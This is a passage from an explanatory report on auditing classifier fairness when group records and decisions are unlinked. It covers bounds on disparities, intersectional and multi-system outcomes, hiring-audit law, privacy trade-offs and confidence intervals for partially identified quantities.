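Neither result can show that a classifier is fair. A lower bound of zero means only that equal error rates are possible, and the true rates may be far apart. In *Bounding the Fairness and Accuracy of Classifiers from Population Statistics* (2020), Sabato and Yom-Tov described finding a useful upper bound on discrepancy as an open problem that may need further assumptions. Even a perfect classifier, which flags exactly the 10% of people who are truly positive, has the same totals as one that flags an entirely different 10% and is wrong about 20% of people.

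## What do separate results by attribute or by system leave unknown about combinations?

An auditor may know everyone's group and decision, but reporting results for one attribute at a time can leave readers unable to work out the results for combinations. Suppose a lender received 250 applications each from Black women, Black men, White women and White men. It approved 50% of women, 50% of men, 50% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants. Each row of approval rates below fits all four results.

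| Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the lender approved x Black women, it must have approved 250 − x Black men, because it approved 250 Black applicants in total, and 250 − x White women, because it approved 250 women in total. That leaves x approvals for White men. The auditor has all three pairwise tables of sex, race and decision, but they leave one number, x, undetermined. Here x can be any whole number from 0 to 250.

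The possible range is narrower when approval rates are closer to 0% or 100%. If the lender approved 90% of women, men, Black applicants and White applicants alike, Black women's rate would be between 80% and 100%. If it approved 10% of each, their rate would be between 0% and 20%.

A small combined group can fare very differently from the rest without much effect on anyone else's figures. Suppose there are 50 Black women, 50 Black men, 450 White women and 450 White men. If the lender approved about 56% of White women and 44% of White men, it could refuse every Black woman and approve every Black man, and all four published rates would still be 50%.

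Parity in every combined group does guarantee parity for each attribute. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama prove in *Intersectional Fairness* (2023) that the largest gap between groups can't grow when an auditor drops an attribute. For example, the approval rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black and White women, so it lies between them. The same is true of true positive rates and error rates. If an auditor publishes counts for the finest combinations, readers can work out all the coarser results.

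### When do separate results determine the combined ones?

Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combined groups, and even a large dataset may have few or no people in some of them. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, ask when an auditor can use separate results for each attribute instead. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio of two groups' chances of receiving the same decision, so 0 means equal chances.

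For approvals, two conditions are sufficient. The attributes must be independent of one another among all applicants, and also among approved applicants. Approval rates then multiply. If s is the overall approval rate,

rate for Black women = s × (rate for women / s) × (rate for Black applicants / s)

Suppose instead that, with the same four equal groups, the lender approved 45% of women, 55% of men, 45% of Black applicants and 55% of White applicants. Under the two conditions, it approved 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5% of Black women and 0.5 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 60.5% of White men. The ratio for each attribute alone is 45 / 55 = 0.82, which passes a four-fifths test, but the ratio between Black women and White men is 0.67, which fails. Under these conditions, exact parity on each attribute carries over to the combinations, but small disparities compound.

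In the first table, sex and race are independent among applicants in every row, because the four groups are the same size. They are independent among approved applicants only in the row where every rate is 50%. Assuming independence among approved applicants therefore amounts to choosing a value for the free number.

Molina and Loiseau's main proposition also covers refusals, so it requires independence among refused applicants too. For a yes-or-no decision, all the independence conditions can hold together only if at most one of the attributes is related to the decision. Suppose the lender approved both women and Black applicants less often, and sex and race were independent within each decision. The refused applicants would then include larger shares of women and of Black people than the approved applicants. Pooling the two groups would create an association between sex and race, which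 contradicts independence among all applicants. Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real data almost never meet their conditions.

They therefore derive a bound that allows for departures from independence. Except in a share δ of comparisons,

log ratio between combined groups ≤ sum of the largest log ratios for each attribute + 2√2 × s* / √δ

where s* measures how far the attributes are from meeting the conditions. The bound is loose. With δ at 10%, an s* of just 0.1 adds 0.89 to the right-hand side, enough to let the ratio be 2.4 times as large. Estimating s* also takes records that show all the attributes together, so an auditor who has only the separate results can't use the bound.

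The exception for a share δ of comparisons can hide large differences between groups. Each comparison draws a decision at random, then draws two groups in proportion to their numbers among people who received that decision. A group that the lender almost never approves therefore rarely appears in a comparison of approval rates. Suppose the lender approves 2% of Black women and White men, and 98% of Black men and White women. Only about 4% of comparisons would show a difference, so with δ at 10% the unfairness measure would be zero, even though some groups' approval rates are 49 times as high as others'.

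Molina and Loiseau tested their methods on about 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census. They trained a model to predict poverty and compared its predictions across 12 sets of eight attributes, including sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home. The sum of the separate log ratios was reasonably close to the true largest gap between combined groups. The guaranteed bounds were far above the true gap, and Molina and Loiseau call them "not very effective". The approximation improved when they measured some attributes jointly, where the data allowed, and treated each bundle as one attribute.

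The good result for the approximation may not extend to other models. The test included only sets of attributes for which every combined group received both predictions, so it excluded cases where a model gives everyone in a group the same prediction. In random joint distributions with ten attributes, the approximation was close to zero whatever the true gaps were, because each attribute's rate was an average over 512 combinations and the differences between them cancelled out.

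### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires some combined results by law. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out these requirements. The rule took effect in July 2023. According to CIO Dive, an audit must calculate selection rates and impact ratios (the ratios in the four-fifths rule) by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

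If the law covered lending, an audit of the lender with four equal groups would therefore have to report Black women's approval rate directly. The minimum list includes only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can meet it without reporting results for older Black women, for example.

Pooling can hide disparities too. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers for one audit, and Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that its worked example appears to merge all the data. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applications were screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all positions, every racial group's selection rate was more than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. They also applied the four-fifths rule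 to each position separately, counting only statistically significant differences.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Share of the group's applications that went to positions with adverse impact against it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 55.1% | 0.6% |
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 25.9% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 35.4% |

A reader who saw only the results for women would think that women had almost nothing to worry about. Part of the increase from 26% for Black applicants to 44% for Black women may come from the test itself, which compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. That highest rate tends to be higher among many combined groups than among a few. These figures cover only applicants who reported the relevant attributes, and about 60% of applicants did not report their race.

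In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

### Rejected by one lender or by all of them

Separate results for each system also leave unknown how many people are refused by more than one. Suppose 1,000 people apply to two lenders, and each lender refuses 30% of them. By the bounds for two events, both lenders could refuse the same 300 people, no one in common, or any number in between. If their decisions were independent, they would both refuse about 90 people.

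Suppose the applicants fall into two groups of 500, and each lender refuses 30% of each group. Neither lender has any demographic disparity, but the following outcome is possible.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 refuses | 30% | 30% |
| Lender 2 refuses | 30% | 30% |
| Both refuse | 30% | 0% |
| At least one approves | 70% | 100% |

In group A both lenders refuse the same people, and in group B they refuse different ones. The share of people refused by both lenders is therefore 30 points higher in group A, and no audit of a single lender could detect this difference. More lenders wouldn't necessarily help group A, because even if ten lenders each refused 30% of the group, they could all refuse the same 30%.

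Outcome homogenization is the tendency of the same people to get bad results from many systems. Researchers usually compare how often this happens with how often it would happen if the systems' decisions were independent. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, did this for commercial systems that recognise emotions in faces, spoken commands or the sentiment of a text. Each of their 11 datasets had known correct answers and predictions from three systems. Four of the datasets appear below, with the possible range and the independent rate calculated from the published error rates.

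| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Possible range for all three failing | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET (faces) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 0 to 27.7% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 0 to 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| IMDB (text) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 0 to 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0 to 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

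On all 11 datasets, the systems failed together more often than independence would predict, and their joint failure rate was often about half the maximum the bounds allow. Multiplying the error rates on WAIMAI would have underestimated the joint failure rate by a factor of about 20.

Some items are harder than others, which would make any set of systems fail together. Toups and colleagues found that the systems failed together more often on images that human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that nearly everyone labelled the same way. Difficulty alone would explain the pattern only if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. The systems may also share training data or components, but their owners disclose too little to test that. In earlier experiments, several of the same researchers found that training models on the same data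 reliably increased the overlap in their failures, while building them on the same pretrained model had mixed effects.

The overlap in errors can also differ between groups. Toups and colleagues examined two models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 656 images with biopsy results. Both models misclassified the same image 8.2 percentage points more often for the darkest skin tones than they would have if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. Two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, but that overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone.

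### How often do job applicants fail everywhere?

These studies concern test items, whereas the pymetrics records track real applicants across employers by a unique identifier. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from pymetrics, as did 4% of those who applied to ten (about 20 of 522 people). The company rejects 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions were unrelated, very roughly 3% of people applying to four positions and 0.02% of those applying to ten would be rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications.

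The reason is that an applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days, and every model that assesses the applicant in that time uses them. In 42 cases, different companies even used the same model.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejection was about as common as it would be if the decisions were independent. For two applications, for example, the rate was 58.2%, against 57.7% under independence. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of screening by one vendor. But the experimenters had deliberately made the fictitious applicants equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers who judged them separately but competently would still tend to reject the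 same ones. Without an outside measure of ability, the pymetrics data aren't enough to separate the effect of the shared vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

Using different models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated employers who each pick a language model at random to rank the same résumés and interview the top quarter. Four employers would be enough to interview everyone if their choices never overlapped. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random. Some of that overlap may be justified, since models that judge résumés well should agree about people who don't fit the job. But Kim and colleagues also found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially the more accurate ones.

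*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether such overlap is harmful. It considers who ends up with a job rather than who passes the screening, and suggests that even the extreme case, where all firms' decisions are as correlated as possible, may be fairly benign. If employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, rejecting the same applicant everywhere doesn't reduce the number of people in work. This argument addresses only the total number of people without jobs. An auditor would still need the joint distribution to tell whether the people rejected everywhere belong mostly to one group, because no employer's own results show this.

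Regulators rarely have the records to find out how results combine. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the annual workforce data US employers file are aggregated and anonymous, so nobody can use them to follow a person across employers. The researchers suggest that agencies get data from hiring vendors instead.

### Replacing one system with another

A lender replaces its approval system, and the approval rate rises from 70% to 75%. More people can now borrow, but the new system may refuse some applicants whom the old one would approve. The old system approves 70% and the new one refuses 25%, so the share of applicants in this group lies between max(0, 0.70 + 0.25 − 1) = 0 and min(0.70, 0.25) = 25%.

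| | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lose approval | 0% | 25% |
| Gain approval | 5% | 30% |
| Approved by both systems | 70% | 45% |
| Refused by both systems | 25% | 0% |

The share of applicants who gain approval always exceeds the share who lose it by five points. In the most extreme case, the new system approves everyone the old one refused, and more than half of all applicants get a different decision. Even if the approval rate rose by five points in every group, the losses could be concentrated in one group.

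A small net gain in accuracy can conceal many individual changes. Toups and colleagues report that when Amazon updated its sentiment analysis system between 2020 and 2021, the system gained 303 correct answers on the roughly 12,000 WAIMAI texts. The update corrected 78 texts that Amazon's system and its two rivals had all got wrong. But it also introduced errors on 78 others that both rivals were already getting wrong, so the number of texts that all three got wrong didn't fall. The 78 corrections were 11.6% of all the update's corrections, which implies about 670 corrections and about 370 new errors in total.

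Unlike a missing group record, this joint distribution is easy to get if the lender still has both systems. The lender can run them on the same applications and count the decisions that differ. Bommasani and colleagues did something similar when they asked pymetrics to score 1,000 past applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant it scored passed at least 52 of them. But the company had since rebuilt its infrastructure and could score only 939 of the applicants, so an auditor who wants to compare an old system with a new one should do it before the owner retires the old one.

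### Outcomes with and without a treatment

Running both systems works because a decision on paper doesn't change the applicant, but a medical treatment can change the patient. Suppose a randomised trial finds that 70% of patients recover without a drug and 75% recover with it. These are the same percentages as in the lender's case, so again the range is 0 to 25%, here for the share of patients who would recover without the drug but not with it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Giving the same patient the drug at one time and not at another solves this problem only if the illness returns to the same state in between.

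Dividing patients into strata can still narrow the range. Suppose half the patients are old and half are young, and that the trial gives these recovery rates:

| | Without the drug | With the drug | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 70% | 20% to 30% |
| Young | 50% | 80% | 0% to 20% |
| All | 70% | 75% | 10% to 25% |

The rates by age show that the drug harms some patients, although the overall rates were compatible with it harming nobody. At least a fifth of old patients would recover without the drug but not with it, though the rates can't identify which ones.

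## What extra data or assumptions narrow the range, and what do they cost?

The fourth lender's own file and a census show only that its demographic disparity is between 19 and 80 points, a 61-point range. More records of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. The table lists the options that could, with their effect on this lender where it can be calculated.

| Option | What it adds | Range for the disparity | Can the separate files refute it? | Main cost |
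|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finer proxy | Surnames in the second neighbourhood | 25 to 58 points | Not an assumption | Smaller strata, closer guesses about individuals |
| Smoothness | Similar strata have similar group make-up | From 19–80 down to one value, depending on the limit | Only if the limit is too strict | Nobody can observe the right limit |
| Sign restriction | Two associations have the same sign | 35 to 71 points | No | Wrong answer if the signs differ |
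| Conditional independence | No association within neighbourhoods | 35 points exactly | No | Often false |
| Partly labelled data | Group records for a subset, used to check the signs | 35 to 71 points if both are positive | No, but the labels can | A survey or a match to other records |
| Group predictor with known errors | A limit on how many people are in the wrong group | Up to 10 points either way for one X-ray classifier's true positive rates | Yes, for its main condition | A very accurate predictor |
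| Linked sample of 400 | Group and decision for the same people | About 9 points either side of the estimate | Not an assumption | Non-response, sensitive records |

### Smoothness

The basic bounds treat every stratum separately. If the proxy is income, they allow approved applicants earning $50,000 to have a very different racial make-up from approved applicants earning $51,000. Kallus and colleagues limit such jumps with a smoothness condition. For any two values z and z′ of the proxy,

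|P(A | decision, z) − P(A | decision, z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

where d is a distance that the analyst chooses, and grows as the two incomes move apart. The condition ties together free numbers that were separate before.

To see its effect, we can treat the fourth lender's two neighbourhoods as two income brackets. The analyst sets a limit on how far group A's share of approved applicants can differ between the brackets, and applies the same limit to its share of refused applicants.

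| Largest difference allowed | Disparity |
|---|---|
| No limit | 19 to 80 points |
| 70 points | 35 to 80 |
| 50 points | 65 to 80 |
| 45 points | 73 |
| 40 points | No table fits |

The data rule out a limit of 40 points, but they can't determine whether 45, 50 or 70 is right. Bharti, Yi and Sulam object to assuming smoothness in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2023) because nobody can verify it without data on the full joint distribution. Kallus and colleagues accept that, and suggest using knowledge of the subject to justify the assumption.

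The mortgage study used the strictest limit consistent with the data. That rule would give the fourth lender a disparity of exactly 73 points, though nothing known about the lender supports that figure. Even so, the rule narrowed the mortgage bounds only modestly and left the size of the White–Black gap uncertain. The method also needs a sensible measure of distance between strata, which is available for incomes but not for surnames.

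### Sign restrictions

Monotone ecological inference, described earlier for voters and vaccination, assumes only the signs of two associations. An auditor can apply it to approvals instead of votes. The between-group association is positive if members of A are approved more often than their neighbours in B, and the within-group association is positive if applicants of either group are approved more often where A is more common.

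The two single estimates from the same probabilities, 35 points by weighting and 71 by regression, then become limits.

| Assumption | Disparity |
|---|---|
| None | 19 to 80 points |
| Between-group association zero or positive | 35 to 80 |
| Between-group association zero or negative | 19 to 35 |
| Within-group association zero or positive | 19 to 71 |
| Within-group association zero or negative | 71 to 80 |
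| Both have the same sign | 35 to 71 |

The last row is plausible for many lenders. Local wealth could raise approval rates for everyone in neighbourhoods where A is common, and members of A could also be approved more often than their neighbours, as White applicants usually were in Chen and colleagues' mortgage data.

But suppose the fourth lender runs a programme that helps applicants from group B. It approves 710 members of A and 90 of B in the first neighbourhood, and 40 and 260 in the second. Group B has the higher approval rate in both neighbourhoods, yet the overall disparity favours A by 29 points. An auditor who assumed matching signs would report a range of 35 to 71 points, which excludes the true figure. The auditor could never detect the mistake from the lender's file and the census, because equal rates within each neighbourhood always fit those data.

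### Learning the signs from a labelled subset

If some applicants' groups are recorded, an auditor can check the signs instead of guessing them. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2024), Elzayn, Black and colleagues use a small labelled subset to check the signs and the full file to calculate the two estimates.

Write Y = 1 for an approved applicant and G = 1 for a member of group A, with 0 otherwise. Let m be the probability that G = 1 given the applicant's proxies, and Δ the true disparity. The weighted estimate leaves out any association between decision and group among people with the same m, so in this notation

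weighted estimate = Δ − E[Cov(Y, G | m)] / Var(G)

The regression estimate is Cov(Y, m) / Var(m). To find its error, split the covariance of decision and probability into a part within the two true groups and a part between them. Moving from group B to group A raises the average approval rate by Δ and the average m by Var(m) / Var(G), as long as the probabilities are correct. The part between groups is the product of those two differences and Var(G), which is Δ × Var(m). So

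Cov(Y, m) = E[Cov(Y, m | G)] + Δ × Var(m)

regression estimate = Δ + E[Cov(Y, m | G)] / Var(m)

Variances are positive, so the true value lies between the two estimates if the two residual covariances have the same sign. If the signs differ, both estimates fall on the same side of the true value.

In the earlier table where the fourth lender's true disparity is 42 points, the covariance among neighbours is 0.0175, which makes the weighted estimate 7 points too low. The covariance within groups is 0.0355, which makes the regression estimate 29 points too high.

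The same algebra works for true positive rates if the auditor keeps only the people with a positive outcome, but the group probabilities must then be correct for those people. A census gives group A's share of all residents in a neighbourhood, which may differ from its share of the residents who would repay.

#### The voter data

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method in six southern US states where voters report their race. In each state they trained a logistic regression to predict who voted in 2016, then measured the gap in its predictions between Black voters and all others. They used 150,000 records per state and revealed the true race of only 1,500 people. They estimated everyone's race probabilities from names and small census areas.

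They compared their bounds with those of Kallus and colleagues for demographic disparity and the gaps in true and false positive rates. Both sets of bounds contained the true disparity every time, allowing for sampling error. The new bounds were 3.8 times tighter on average and up to 5.5 times tighter, and they almost always showed which group was favoured. On the COMPAS records of US defendants, with 613 of 1,226 people labelled, the new bounds were 1.69 times tighter on average and up to 2.04 times tighter.

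The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the rival bounds use no labels. They consistently covered at least −50 to +50 points, so bounds 5.5 times as tight would still span about 18 points. A random sample of 1,500 labelled voters can give a narrower range without any bracketing. If a quarter of them were Black, comparing the two groups' average predictions would give a margin of error of at most about 6 points either way.

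The bracket is more useful when the labelled people are too unrepresentative to estimate the size of the disparity but can still reliably show the signs of the two covariances. An unclear sign isn't a serious problem either, since a covariance near zero usually means that the corresponding estimate is nearly right.

A developer can go further than an auditor and force the signs by making them constraints when training the model. In all 12 experiments on Florida voters, models that Elzayn and colleagues trained this way kept the disparity within the chosen limit on new data. Models trained with a fairness constraint on the labelled subset alone never did.

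### Worst cases from a group predictor

Kallus and colleagues' bounds need the group shares and decision rates for every value of the proxy. This is infeasible for medical images, because every image is different. Bharti and colleagues replace the proxy with a single predicted group for each person, and examine how much the predictor's mistakes could distort an audit of error rates.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for loans and 1,000 of them would repay. The predictor puts 500 of those 1,000 in group A, where the lender approved 400, and 500 in group B, where it approved 350. The measured true positive rates are 80% for A and 70% for B. Tests on other data show that the predictor wrongly puts about 1% of all applicants (20 people) in A and another 1% in B.

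In the worst case, all 40 of these people would repay, the 20 true members of A were approved, and the 20 true members of B were refused. Correcting the labels then raises A's approvals to 420 and lowers B's to 330, with 500 repayers still in each group, so the gap is 84 − 66 = 18 points. If the 40 decisions were reversed, the gap would be 76 − 74 = 2 points. A 2% error rate can therefore move a measured gap of 10 points by up to 8 points in either direction.

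In general, write U₁ for the share of all people whom the predictor wrongly puts in A, U₀ for the share it wrongly puts in B, and r₁ and r₀ for the shares who have a positive outcome and a predicted group of A or B. If U₀ and U₁ are both equal to U, the true gap can differ from the measured one by at most

U × (1/r₁ + 1/r₀)

which here is 0.01 × (4 + 4) = 0.08. The full formula also handles unequal errors. The bounds are tight, because some arrangement of the mistakes attains them.

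The auditor can check their main condition. Each predicted group must contain at least as many approved people, and at least as many refused people, as the predictor's total number of mistakes, so the group's measured rate has to lie between U/r and 1 − U/r. In the example, that range is 4% to 96%. A predictor that was wrong about 20% of applicants, with its mistakes split equally, would need rates between 40% and 60%, and the formula wouldn't apply. The condition failed in one of Bharti and colleagues' tests, on a classifier that predicts public health insurance in California. Their predictor of sex was very accurate, but the classifier's false positive rates were too low.

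Their method worked best in the chest X-ray test. The classifier flags images with any abnormality, and a second model predicts the patient's sex from the image with an error of 2.3%. Without using anyone's recorded sex, they could certify that the true positive rates of women and men differed by no more than about 10 percentage points. They then adjusted the classifier's predictions to minimize this limit, which fell to 6 points.

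Making the rates equal across *predicted* groups gave a weaker guarantee, because the predictor made about twice as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. In a simulation with more lopsided errors, this obvious correction raised the worst-case gap in false positive rates above its starting value. On the X-rays, however, it produced a smaller actual gap than the correction designed for the worst case, though a user without the true groups could not have known this.

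The method is better suited to predicting sex from X-rays than to predicting race from surnames. It also assumes that the predictor has the same error rate on the people being audited as on the people it was tested on.

### What 400 linked records are worth

Suppose the fourth lender grows to many thousands of applicants in the same proportions, and its true approval rates are about 71% in group A and 36% in group B. An auditor draws 400 applicants at random and learns everyone's group. About 220 belong to A and 180 to B. The 95% margin of error for the disparity is

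1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 220 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 180) ≈ 0.09

So the auditor can report 35 points, give or take 9. The unlinked files leave a range of 61 points even with unlimited records. By the same formula, roughly 40 linked records would give an interval about that wide, though the formula is crude for so few people.

This calculation assumes that everyone in the sample answers. Suppose instead that the lender asks all its applicants and half respond. Even if the people who respond in each neighbourhood have the same approval rate and group shares as those who don't, the auditor knows only the disparity among respondents, which is 35 points. For everyone else, the auditor still has only the totals, which allow a disparity of 19 to 80 points. The overall disparity could therefore be anything from 27 to 58 points.

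Under these conditions, the width of the range is the non-response rate times 61 points, or about 6 points with 10% missing and about 30 with 50% missing. Surveying more people at the same response rate doesn't change the width, so an auditor with a fixed budget may do better to follow up persistently with 400 people than to write to 40,000 once.

Treating the respondents as a random sample avoids the wide range, but can give a badly wrong answer. For example, a quarter of the refused applicants in group B might respond, compared with half of all other applicants. Group A's approval rate among respondents would still be 71%, but group B's would rise from 36% to 52%, and the estimated disparity would fall from 35 points to 18. The auditor might notice that 64% of the respondents were approved, compared with 55% of all applicants, but reweighting the respondents to match the 55% would only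 raise the estimate to about 20 points.

Matching people to other records also affects who is in the sample. Elzayn and colleagues describe a study of tax audits that linked some taxpayers to public voter registrations showing race. This avoids a survey but leaves out people who aren't registered to vote. The labelled-subset method of Elzayn and colleagues also assumes that the labelled people come from the same population as everyone else.

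Group records also can't supply a missing true outcome. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, a lender would have to approve some of them at random and take the losses when they default.

### US law on group data in lending

When Kallus and colleagues wrote in 2020, US lenders could ask only mortgage applicants about their race, so a car lender that wanted a linked sample faced a legal barrier as well as a practical one.

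The pressure to measure disparities has since weakened. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, effective 21 July, amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the rule removes every reference to disparate impact, or the "effects test", under which a neutral policy can be illegal because of its results. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, criticises the change as a break with 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

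Greenberg Traurig is unsure whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the statute. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns lenders not to scrap their disparate-impact testing straight away, partly because private plaintiffs may still try to sue. The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine notes that the regulation also keeps a legal privilege for lenders that test themselves and correct what they find, though its wording has changed slightly.

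A 2023 CFPB rule was meant to make small-business lending a second source of linked records. It required institutions making at least 100 such loans a year to report detailed race and ethnicity data, along with prices and reasons for refusal. A narrower rule took effect on 30 June 2026, and lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply, Greenberg Traurig reports. For most other consumer credit, an auditor in late 2026 will probably still need proxies.

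### The EU's exception for bias detection

European law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't on the list, so comparing women with men doesn't require an exception to this restriction, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or put them on the market, process such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened this exception on the grounds that organisations using a system can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems that are not high-risk. Its example is a scoring tool for permit applications that excludes some groups from public services. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the privacy association IAPP.

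The exception now stands in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a*. It covers providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) of both high-risk and other AI systems, but only where the processing is strictly necessary. Six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and security measures include pseudonymisation.
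- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

For deployers, and for providers of systems that aren't high-risk, the article creates no duty to look for bias.

An organisation could test the first condition by calculating the bounds from its unlinked data and checking whether they already answer its question. If the bounds run from 19 to 80 points and it needs to know the size of the disparity, it has a documented reason to collect group records. Synthetic records drawn from the separate tables wouldn't be a substitute, because they contain only the association that their maker assumed. The ban on sharing makes audits harder, since it seems to prevent a company from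 giving linked records to an outside auditor, who would then have to rely on totals that the company calculates.

### The case for not linking

A file that shows each person's ethnicity beside a loan decision can do harm whatever its purpose. Someone could steal it, or the lender could start using ethnicity in its decisions. Kallus and colleagues mention that patients hesitate to tell health plans their race because they fear discrimination. This reluctance leads to non-response, which biases the sample. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026, while the EU was debating its wider exception, the EU's data protection authorities recommended limiting such processing to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

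But keeping the files apart doesn't guarantee privacy. Proxies narrow an auditor's bounds mainly by revealing more about individuals, or about how the lender decides. In the fourth lender's first neighbourhood, at least 87.5% of approved applicants belong to group A, so anyone with the two files can usually guess an approved applicant's group correctly. If a proxy determined group membership exactly, the disparity would be identified and nobody's group would be private. Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a sensitive attribute can itself violate privacy. An audit based on surnames and addresses guesses every applicant's group, usually without asking them, whereas a linked sample of 400 involves asking only those 400 people.

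The auditor also doesn't need to keep the linked file, or even see it, because the disparity depends on four counts: approved and refused applicants in each group. Following recommendations from civil rights groups, Meta has worked with the survey company YouGov to ask users about their race outside its platform. Meta uses secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their records. Small counts can still reveal what happened to individuals, for instance if a table shows that the lender refused all three applicants from some group. The privacy objection is therefore much stronger against permanent files that cover everyone, and against very fine breakdowns, than against a temporary sample of consenting people used to produce only a few large totals.

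## How should an auditor account for sampling error and report the result?

The fourth lender's range of 19 to 80 points was calculated as if its approval rates and group shares were known exactly. Auditors usually have to estimate them, so both endpoints have sampling error, which adds to the uncertainty from the width of the identified set. More records of the same kind reduce only the sampling error.

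Suppose an auditor draws 200 of the lender's files at random, 100 from each neighbourhood, and again finds approval rates of 80% and 30%. The census gives the group shares exactly. If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, the bounds on the disparity become

lower end = 0.91p₁ − 1.11p₂ − 0.20

upper end = 0.91p₁ − 1.11p₂ + 0.40

The approval rates have standard errors of 4.0 and 4.6 points, so each end has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Both ends depend on p₁ and p₂ in the same way, so a sample that puts one end 5 points too high also puts the other 5 points too high.

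### Covering the set or the true value

An auditor can build a 95% confidence interval to contain the whole identified set in 95% of samples, or to contain the true disparity in 95% of samples. Imbens and Manski (2004) drew this distinction in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* and showed that the second kind of interval can be narrower.

| What the interval covers | Standard errors added at each end | Interval for the disparity |
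|---|---|---|
| The whole set | 1.96 | 7 to 92 points |
| The true disparity | 1.645 | 9 to 90 points |

The smaller margin is enough for the true disparity because the disparity can't be near both ends of a wide set. If the disparity is 19 points, the interval misses it only when the estimated lower end is much too high, which has a 5% chance of happening. The upper end is too far away to matter. If the disparity is 50 points, the interval almost never misses it.

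This argument fails for a narrow set. If the set were a single point, adding 1.645 standard errors would cover it only 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore replace 1.645 with a number C that depends on the width of the set. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, C solves

Φ(C + width / standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

C is 1.96 when the width is zero, 1.77 when it is half a standard error, 1.68 at one standard error and about 1.65 at two or more. *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) says this interval has become a standard tool. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that its proof relies on a hidden assumption that the estimate of the width is unusually precise when the true width is close to zero. This assumption generally holds when the estimated lower end can't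 exceed the estimated upper end, as with simple bounds added up over strata.

The narrower interval is enough for testing whether the disparity is zero, but Henry and Onatski (2021), in *Set coverage and robust policy*, show that it can mislead someone guarding against the worst case. In their example, half of a population is male and half is talented, and either all the talented people are men or all are women. A planner can offer education to men, to women or to everyone. Offering it to everyone is the cautious choice, because offering it to one sex could exclude all the talent. If sampling error removes one of the two possibilities from the confidence set, the planner will confidently choose one sex. With the narrower interval, this can happen in up to 10% of samples instead of 5%. Readers of an audit worry about opposite ends of the range, so covering the whole set is the safer default.

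### Trouble near the switching point

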